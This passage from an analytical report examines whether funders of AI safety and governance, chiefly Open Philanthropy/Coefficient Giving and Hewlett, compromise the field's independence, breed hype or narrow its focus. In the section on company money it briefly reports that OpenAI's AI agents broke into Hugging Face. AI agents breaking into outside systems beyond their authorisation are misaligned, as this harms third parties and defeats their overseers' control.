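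The denial is plausible as far as control goes. But a company can capture a funder without giving it instructions, because grantmakers whose friends and former colleagues work at Anthropic may find its arguments easier to believe. To detect this, one would look at who fails to get money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports her accusation and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's own main funder.

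Open Philanthropy's staff have said that most outside guesses about why they turned someone down are wrong. They have also said that some groups they support regularly criticise the leading AI companies and propose rules that nearly all of those companies seem to oppose. These grants are better evidence of independence from the industry than a denial, since anyone can read what the grantees publish. But a funder can support moderate critics of a company and still avoid its fiercest ones, so the grants do not answer Elmore.

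### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was directing the Senate's work on AI regulation, and his three main allies each had a funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

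The practice was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows working for Congress or federal agencies. The critics worried that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. Lazzaro saw the fellowships as Silicon Valley organising to influence the government from the inside.

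The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who objected to the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that places fellows in government offices. He described the arrangement as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress. This confuses the foundation that funds the fellows with the AI industry. Their interests conflict when the foundation supports rules that companies resist, although the distinction is harder to defend when a fellow comes directly from OpenAI.

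Open Philanthropy's staff replied to such criticism in 2024 that nearly all the work they funded in the United States was nonpartisan or bipartisan, that Horizon fellows regularly worked with Republicans, and that the AI teams spent almost no time promoting particular policies. Two of the four senators Lazzaro named, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, are Republicans, which supports the claim about partisanship. But working with both parties doesn't address the charge about priorities, since a donor can influence both in the same direction.

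Hewlett's funding of Mayer's placement at the Federal Communications Commission raises the same objection in principle. But Hewlett had no preferred cyber policy, while Open Philanthropy had firm views on which AI dangers mattered most, and its fellows were in place as Congress considered its first major AI rules. Whether the fellows changed anything is unknown. One way to find out would be to compare the AI bills from offices that had a fellow with those from similar offices that did not.

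### RAND and the executive order

The clearest sign of influence on the executive branch comes from RAND, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Matheny, CSET's founding director, was running RAND by 2023. According to the Washington Examiner, he told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that their analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of that month.

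A leader addressing his own staff has reason to emphasise their influence, but officials clearly used some of RAND's work. Policy institutes exist to influence policy, so this would be a sign of capture by the donor only if RAND had recommended what Open Philanthropy wanted against its own researchers' judgement. The best evidence that it did not is its study of biological attacks, which reached reassuring conclusions.

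RAND and Georgetown's centre may run a greater risk of capture by the government. Matheny moved from Georgetown to the White House and then to RAND, and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Researchers who hope for a similar career have a reason not to embarrass the officials who might hire them. The two institutes also risk being associated with one administration. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and an institute known mainly for shaping it would have been poorly placed to advise his officials.

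### Disagreement and party politics

Berger and Oehlsen cite the opposing studies of biological risk and the essay prize for a critic as examples of support for people who disagree. Open Philanthropy's staff have claimed more broadly that they had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubted that AI posed such risks at all.

The examples show that Open Philanthropy tolerated disagreement, but not how much. A funder could support hundreds of dissenters and still favour the people who agree with it, as in the invented example. Some people in the field also suspect that publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures makes a grant less likely. Even if they are wrong, researchers who share the suspicion will be careful about what they say.

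The evidence suggests that the field's independence from its funders is limited in party politics. Berger and Oehlsen insist that AI safety should stay bipartisan, yet Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy's staff began recommending such work to other donors. They said that millions of dollars were available for it but good proposals were in short supply. They also acknowledged that most people in AI governance were personally left of centre.

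Some critics doubted that other donors could fill the gap, because those donors decline most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends to them. The staff's explanation could also be partly circular, because if conservatives expect the largest funder to be closed to them, few will start institutes or apply, and good proposals will remain scarce.

### Hewlett's claim to be neutral

The Hewlett Foundation faced the same problem in cyber policy. It called itself "a neutral player" that, unlike industry, was not motivated by profit. Its donor was long dead, its income didn't depend on cybersecurity companies, and it backed no particular policy. These conditions protected grantees from two obvious pressures but didn't prevent the leftward tilt that Camber noticed among the experts.

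Unlike Good Ventures, Hewlett funded right-leaning work itself. It made the R Street Institute one of its anchor think tanks, so R Street did not have to find another donor. But R Street was one of several such institutes, and Hewlett funded it after making its largest grants.

A foundation's reputation also depends on its other grants. Hewlett's support for climate campaigns and the Common Core gave a Republican official reason to doubt that it was neutral about anything. Coefficient Giving has a similar difficulty because its main funder, Moskovitz, is a prominent Democratic donor. Its grantees may lose credibility because of that association even if their own work is balanced.

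Hewlett also used Camber's interviews to ask former officials what they wanted. Acting on the answers can make research more useful, but it risks capture by government. If officials' requests set the agenda, researchers will do less work on questions officials would rather avoid, such as whether an agency needs its surveillance powers. The cyber field did keep some independence. The encryption report "Keys Under Doormats" argued against giving law enforcement agencies the access to encrypted messages that they wanted.

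An expert told Informing Change that Hewlett had made the field's response "a lot more open and encompassing and inclusive". That is one person's opinion, from an evaluation Hewlett paid for, but it fits the broader mix of grantees after 2017.

Hewlett's new programme on AI and other technologies will be a harder test of its neutrality. Quantum Computing Report describes the programme as a bridge between industry and government that will look for policies balancing national security with commercial innovation. Groups that worry mainly about privacy, jobs or civil liberties might not see a balance between those two interests as neutral.

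### Accusations in 2026

As AI became a larger political issue, attacks on the field's funders became more common. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the advocacy group Bull Moose Project places Moskovitz at the centre of a network that, it alleges, disguises donors' aims as concern for safety. The group counts $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats.

The *New York Post*'s headline figure of $43.7 billion is misleading. It combines $5.9 billion that the *Post* said the network had spent with another $37.8 billion in pledges. The pledges match Transformer's estimate, made months earlier, of what Anthropic's seven co-founders would give away if they kept their pledges. Nobody had yet given this money or chosen the causes it would support, and it makes up 86% of the total. The *Post* also counted $3.9 billion in Coefficient Giving's grants, much of which went to global health. It attributed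 $611 million, or 1.4% of the total, to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's coverage deceptive.

Other critics have focused on the press. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher, pays the salaries of reporters who work in other newsrooms. The Washington Examiner reported in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that NBC had run a fellow's story with a disclosure that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, partly funds Tarbell. Crozier (2026) made a broader charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that allies of Anthropic support organisations warning about AI's harms.

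Tarbell replied that its donors have no say over what fellows write and that it doesn't choose fellows by ideology. If so, it has dealt with both problems, but a donor can still affect coverage by paying for more reporters on one subject. The NBC disclosure let readers take that into account.

Members of Congress have asked about foreign money. In June 2026, three House Republicans requested a briefing from the FBI and the president's science advisers on foreign campaigns to slow American AI (The Washington Times, 2026). In July, a letter from Rep. Gooden's office (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign-linked groups were breaking disclosure laws. Neither letter made findings. Coefficient Giving's main donors are American, so evidence of foreign influence elsewhere would not show whether those donors had captured the field.

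### Money from AI companies

The largest new risk is that people who own AI companies will become the main funders of the groups that check those companies. Transformer's estimate of $37.8 billion in pledges from Anthropic's co-founders was based on a company valuation of $380 billion. By June 2026 the company was worth $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. At that valuation the same pledges would be worth about $96 billion, if the founders' stakes had not changed. The company has also pledged 5% of its stock, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

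Berger told Smith that the new donors could give roughly $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and the donors spend a tenth of their charitable assets annually. If only 5% of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion, more than the field's main funders combined were expected to give in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, because its wealth depends on OpenAI and its board helps oversee the company's safety. In 2026 it announced that Christiano, by then an official at the US government's centre for AI standards, would join its board and safety committee. He brings knowledge that few outsiders have. But a grantee whose published findings seriously damaged OpenAI would also reduce the value of its funder's assets.

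Donations from Anthropic's employees could create a subtler problem. Anthropic's new scaling policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has pointed out that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best able to do the reviewing. Reviewers who own no shares might therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

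Grantees have adopted different rules on taking money from AI companies and their employees. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It said it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Tarbell also refuses personal donations from employees of the leading companies. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the companies themselves. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have published no rules on donations from AI company employees.

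Even a strict rule can miss money that arrives through pooled funds. Coefficient Giving now runs funds that outside donors can join, as do other advisers. An institute that refuses a cheque from an Anthropic employee could still receive that person's money through such a fund, unless the fund tracks whose money pays for which grant.

One advantage of pooled money is that the donor has less say over any single grantee. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, and Berger told Smith that it would clearly not exist without philanthropy. A reviewer with that kind of backing can risk losing a company's goodwill. But The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on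 a $36m grant* points out that the next wave of such money depends on the AI companies themselves going public. If Anthropic's shareholders came to pay for Redwood, OpenAI could fairly object that a rival's owners were funding the people investigating it.

Companies also spend directly on politics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes a donation to Public First, a group opposing a political fund that planned to spend $125 million electing supporters of lighter regulation. Anthropic said it wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims and, if necessary, block dangerous models. Those rules would apply to Anthropic too, but when a company and independent institutes support similar rules, the institutes need to be able to show that they reached their position without the company's help.

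### Which safeguards left evidence

Hewlett made changes after Camber's criticism, but it can't show that R Street's work made conservatives trust the field more, because nobody asked them again.

Open Philanthropy can point to grantees who contradicted it. It has much less public evidence that its conflict-of-interest rules work, though they may work well in private. A stronger test of independence would compare renewal rates for researchers whose findings support its views and researchers whose findings contradict them. Suppose, in another invented example, that it renews 80 of 100 grants (80%) in the first group and 10 of 20 (50%) in the second. The gap might mean that the funder punishes disagreement, or that the second group did worse work. Outside reviewers could score both groups' methods without seeing their conclusions. If renewal rates still differed for equally good work, that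 would be evidence of capture by the donor's views.

METR's refusals are better evidence than any written rule that industry has not captured it, because they cost it money. As Coefficient Giving takes on donors with AI fortunes, it could offer similar evidence by publishing which grants their money may not support.

None of these measures helps much if one organisation still decides who enters the field. Hewlett's new programme is small beside Coefficient Giving's, but it has no stake in an AI company and hasn't spent a decade choosing the field's experts. It could do the most for the field's independence by supporting competent people whom Coefficient Giving has turned down.

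## Avoiding hype and early narrowing

Even in an independent field, money, press attention and alarming claims can grow faster than the evidence. The field can also narrow before anyone knows which questions matter. Such hype makes early narrowing more likely, because people who feel rushed stop looking for problems outside the urgent one.

### How a funder can inflate a field

A hits-based funder accepts a much lower chance of success when the stakes are high, so applicants who learn this have a reason to describe the stakes as enormous. Hewlett's expected-return formula also rewarded exaggerated benefits, though the foundation's staff had to write down a number that someone could challenge.

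Rapid funding adds to the pressure. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to causes linked to effective altruism through the Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues found that many of the fund's grants strengthened the communities around these causes and their influence on how outsiders think about AI. FTX then went bankrupt and the fund dissolved in the same month that ChatGPT was released, so nobody can tell how far the field would have shrunk without the sudden public interest.

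Press attention can also misrepresent expert opinion. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. One of her co-authors, Klaudia Jaźwińska, regards this as a distortion. A fifth could be accurate, since the lists measure influence, but readers might easily mistake it for the share of experts who hold AI safety views.

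Weak checking of results is a better sign of hype than press coverage. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, which hyped work usually omits. A funder could help cheaply by paying a second team to try to replicate the results that other researchers rely on most.

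### What slowed cryonics and nanotechnology

Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2017, examines how young fields grow, using cases chosen partly for their resemblance to research on AI risk. Two of the fields hardly grew. One is cryonics, the freezing of people whom doctors cannot save, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Its practitioners had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. The other is molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the US government launched in 2000 and wrote into law in 2003, largely excluded the field's founder, Eric Drexler, and preferred more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

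Advocates in both fields courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they belittled the scientists closest to their subject, who were best able to test their ideas. Cryobiologists and chemists resented the attention the advocates received, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in large sums of money. According to a history by a supporter of cryonics, cryobiologists called its practitioners frauds, changed their societies' rules to keep them out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

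Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Another of his cases, free-market economics, also weakens the lesson. Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* reached a mass audience through *Reader's Digest* in 1945, long before the movement became dominant, and the publicity doesn't seem to have hurt it. But Hayek and his allies then spent decades winning over academics, which the advocates of cryonics never managed.

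AI safety made some of the same mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world outside universities and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists about the field's future and its mistakes, which they said included insularity, pushing fringe views, relying too much on theoretical arguments and neglecting policy. The sample may not represent the field, but these insiders had little reason to be harsh.

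The field most obviously related to AI safety is AI ethics, whose researchers study harms that already occur, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers in each field were linked mainly to others in the same field, with fragile connections between the two groups. Still, AI safety avoided the fate of cryonics. Prominent computer scientists joined the field, and governments hired its experts. But its separation from AI ethics has left it without a ready supply of people who know how AI already affects the public.

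### Making a wave or riding one

Hewlett Foundation staff asked whether they had created the surge of interest in cyber policy or merely benefited from it, and decided they had done both. Much of the interest came from events. The foundation pointed to the hacks of Sony Pictures and the Democratic National Committee and to the WannaCry and NotPetya malware attacks. These attacks did real damage, so the interest that followed was based on evidence, not hype.

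A funder that expands as news coverage grows can leave people trained for work that disappears when the coverage fades. Hewlett more than tripled its commitment to cybersecurity in 2014 after the subject became popular, and universities later enrolled more students than the field had jobs for.

Open Philanthropy started its AI work seven years before ChatGPT, so it cannot have started in response to the hype that followed ChatGPT's release. The more serious charge is that it helped create hype by spreading alarming claims that the evidence did not support.

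### The forecast of 2016

Open Philanthropy's best-known claim was that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen recall that the forecast felt "very bold at the time". They also say that Open Philanthropy thought the most likely outcomes from AI were positive. An organisation trying to alarm the public would probably have given a higher probability and left out the positive outlook.

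Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of superhuman AI draws attention away from the systems already exercising power over people. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both treat AI's course as inevitable. In *A Roadmap for Action*, it urges the public to contest how companies and governments use the technology. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed complained that AI safety is so loosely defined that its supporters can't point to specific successes. She also wanted the field's leading figures to explain what society would lose if they were wrong.

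AI progress since 2016 has refuted part of this criticism. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen cited early signs that AI could soon automate software engineering, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anyone who dismissed powerful AI as a fantasy in 2016 was wrong, and the 10% estimate now looks cautious.

But transformative AI would have to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Automating programming at a few companies falls far short of that, and the forecast still has ten years to run. Rapid progress also does not show that a catastrophe is likely. It makes the question more urgent for people who fear loss of control, and equally for those who fear that employers and police forces will misuse the systems.

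Even the outcome in 2036 will be a weak test of Open Philanthropy's 10% forecast. Suppose a sceptic put the chance of transformative AI by then at 1%. If it arrives, Open Philanthropy will have given that outcome ten times as much probability as the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome only 1.1 times as much (99% against 90%). When a funder gives an event a low probability, its failure to happen is therefore little evidence against the forecast. The funder should also make predictions about the intervening years, so that others can check whether its picture of the future is proving accurate.

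Confident short-term forecasts are easier to test. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once that time had passed, which will be between 2027 and 2029.

A funder could also be right about the pace of progress and still have contributed to it. Ahmed cited the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who thinks that warnings about AI's power advertise the companies that build it. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have had a similar effect. Any such effect is probably small compared with that of ChatGPT, which let millions of people see for themselves what the technology could do.

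### Where each funder drew the line

Hewlett defined cyber policy broadly. In a 2017 internal memo quoted by Informing Change, it included internet governance, net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), encryption, surveillance and privacy as well as computer security. This broad definition let specialists in each subject see themselves as part of the field and continue their own work. Informing Change listed this breadth first among its reasons for thinking Hewlett had made a difference.

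Within what Muehlhauser called the "large tent" of AI governance, Open Philanthropy concentrated on transformative AI, and especially on the catastrophes it might cause, partly because so few others did. He thought their reluctance understandable, since the subject was speculative, further ahead than most organisations plan, and perhaps impossible to forecast even roughly.

A funder's focus can influence a debate beyond the work it pays for. Berger and Oehlsen write that they often find proposed rules on smaller-scale harms too restrictive, and are typically sceptical of regulation that would do little about the worst risks. A group campaigning for rules against biased hiring software could therefore face doubts about the value of those rules from the largest funder in AI governance.

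Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, shows how such a focus works in practice. It invited proposals in six areas:

- technical tools for governance;
- government policy;
- the policies of leading AI companies;
- international agreements;
- law;
- analysis of how catastrophes might happen.

Coefficient Giving excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". It told applicants that familiarity with its perspective would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. The advice is reasonable, since critics who understand an argument usually criticise it better, but the advice also favours people who already know the funder's terms and ideas.

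The terms of the call also narrowed the field, though less obviously, by discouraging new organisations with broad aims. Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support than for project grants, and expected recipients of general support to continue the kind of work at which they had already succeeded. Georgetown's CSET, which began with a wide remit and no record, would have struggled under this call, although Coefficient Giving can still make such a grant outside it.

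The call also looked more like Hewlett's method than Karnofsky's. It asked for a theory of change, and its usual first grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with possible renewal after the funder had seen results. After the call closed, Coefficient Giving moved staff towards finding gaps in the field themselves. It expects to hold more calls but has not decided when.

Coefficient Giving funds work on the benefits of AI as well as its catastrophic risks. For example, it has supported the biochemist David Baker's use of AI to develop vaccines for diseases such as hepatitis C and syphilis. But this does little for people studying AI's everyday harms.

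### Foundations with a broader agenda

The MacArthur Foundation has supported some of that work. Its *Diagnosing the Problems with AI in Governance* presents essays from two grantees, the publication Tech Policy Press and the research institute Data & Society, on surveillance, the exploitation of workers, military spending and exaggerated claims for AI. MacArthur also helped pay for the nuclear task force of 1991, so it has backed both a narrow campaign against one catastrophe and a wide inquiry into who controls a technology.

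Hewlett's new programme falls between the two. The announcement, in a copy posted by the trading platform Webull, lists "the information ecosystem" alongside power grids, water systems and hospitals among the things to protect from AI-enabled threats. The programme's three priorities don't name privacy or surveillance, which were named in the old cyber programme, so Hewlett has defined AI more narrowly than it defined cybersecurity.

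In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a definition that would cover all of this. On this simple view, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so research on biased hiring and research on loss of control belong to the same field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the simple view conflicts with how many people in the field talk about AI safety, including a habit of defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems.

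A broad definition alone would not change what researchers study, because the cost of methods also matters. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder could buy 200 computational papers for the price of one $200,000 study. If it judges a programme by the number of papers, it will learn a lot about models but little about the people who use them. The paper also found this bias in past calls for technical alignment research, including one from OpenAI and one from the British government's AI Security Institute.

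Companies' rules can also narrow a field. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of AI safety's treatment of race, points out that leading developers write safety frameworks around catastrophic harms with little public consultation. These frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and the tests affect which research can attract money and get published. Coefficient Giving's call invited work on such frameworks. If a funder and a company share a view of which risks are serious, they can narrow a field together without coordinating.

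### How a community comes to agree

Ahmed and her colleagues studied how people enter AI safety and come to share its beliefs through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They began in 2022 with the recipients of Future Fund money and also interviewed people in the field. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

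They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a campus reading group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on web forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Nobody pressures the student. But much of this research appears without peer review, and people build on it quickly because they think the problem is urgent, so a shared mistake could spread far before an outsider noticed it.

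The study can't show how uniform the field's opinions are. A donor chooses grantees partly for their outlook, so researchers who start with one donor's grantees are likely to find a close-knit group. The study's researchers chose not to examine other communities in depth, so it is unclear whether AI safety is more uniform than, say, AI ethics. Ahmed has said that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them accepted effective altruism or its concern for the distant future. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* questioned the usual story of an AI takeover and worried instead about inequality or the collapse of institutions.

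The methods are not unusual either. Muehlhauser found that most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships and courses, had been tried before and often worked. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers that Muehlhauser also studied, used much the same methods, and both its supporters and its opponents think it succeeded. Ahmed's findings are more useful as a warning about what happens when one donor pays for all these methods at once.

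Effective altruists chose AI safety partly because it was neglected, and Ahmed's strongest point is that it no longer is. If she is right, the best argument for the narrow focus has weakened since 2015, and a funder that relied on that argument should now compare the value of another grant on catastrophic risk with the value of one on something the field still ignores.

### What breadth costs

Hewlett's experience shows the drawbacks of defining a field broadly. An expert on net neutrality and an expert on criminal networks of hijacked computers may have the same funder but few methods, colleagues or employers in common. A company that needs one of them will advertise for a telecommunications lawyer or a security engineer, which may partly explain why demand for cyber policy graduates stayed low. After ten years, grantees still described a divide between technologists and policy experts.

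A broad approach is also slow. Hewlett took several years to settle on its three main aims, and its evaluators struggled to connect the think tanks it funded with particular policies. If Open Philanthropy had defined AI governance as broadly in 2015, its few grantees would have had to cover everything from hiring software to nuclear command systems, probably without studying any of it in depth.

Bioethics shows what a small, focused field can do with good timing. In the late 1960s, scandals in medical research and new techniques such as heart transplants raised questions that American doctors preferred not to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took up these questions. Foundations helped pay for the field's first two major institutes, the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were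 ready to give it. Open Philanthropy estimates that $10–20 million helped transform medical ethics in the United States.

The bioethicists' early views then became hard to change. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 about 84% of schools did. Teachers needed a textbook, and the one available was *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by two early members of the Kennedy Institute. Generations of doctors learned to reason from its four principles. The early bioethicists were also more cautious about new treatments than most doctors were, and the laws and court decisions they influenced still carry great weight. People disagree about whether that was good for patients.

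AI governance could follow the same path. If legislators write their first major AI laws with advice from a field that has studied mainly catastrophic risk, those laws may deal well with dangerous models but neglect AI's use in workplaces, schools and policing for decades. If the field instead spreads its work too thinly across all these subjects, legislators might rely on AI companies for advice about them. The European Union's AI Act regulates some present harms and includes a section on the risks of the most general models, so legislators can work on both at once.

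A funder could keep its main focus and still set aside a small share of its money for questions outside it. A tenth of Coefficient Giving's estimated $400 million for AI safety in 2025 would have been $40 million, more than twice what Hewlett's whole cyber programme spent in an average year. That could support several teams working on subjects the funder thinks less important, and those teams could expand if the funder turned out to be wrong.

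### Noticing it early

Even the proposals a funder rejects from an open call can be useful to it. Each year, staff could record the share of proposals they rejected only because the subject was out of scope. If that share rose from 10% to 40%, outsiders would either be misunderstanding the call or seeing problems that the funder didn't. Staff who look for gaps themselves will find only the ones they can imagine, so when Coefficient Giving closed its call in January, it lost a way to learn about problems it had missed.

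A funder could also measure how evenly it spreads its money, using the earlier calculation for the number of equally large funders. If the six subjects in Coefficient Giving's call received equal amounts, the result would be 6. If one received 75% and the others 5% each, it would be about 1.7. A falling number would be worth investigating but wouldn't prove a mistake, because one subject may deserve most of the money. The measure also misses topics outside the six subjects, so a funder should use a list that somebody else has drawn up.

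Grantees' opinions can narrow even while their topics stay varied. A funder could survey its grantees anonymously every year, asking how likely they think a catastrophe is and which policies would prevent it. If their answers converged after an important experiment, they would probably be learning from it, but if they converged in a year without much new evidence, they might only be learning from one another. The funder could also ask officials which of their questions no grantee could answer, to find gaps in the grantees' expertise.

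The most direct method is to ask somebody to criticise the whole strategy. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation on the conservative legal movement, which had little to show for its money outside the economic study of law. He thought the movement depended too much on business, wasted effort on activities that were easy to measure and neglected the universities. Several foundations then moved money from the work he had criticised to new organisations, with great success. Horowitz wanted the movement to win, which probably made its donors more willing to listen to him.
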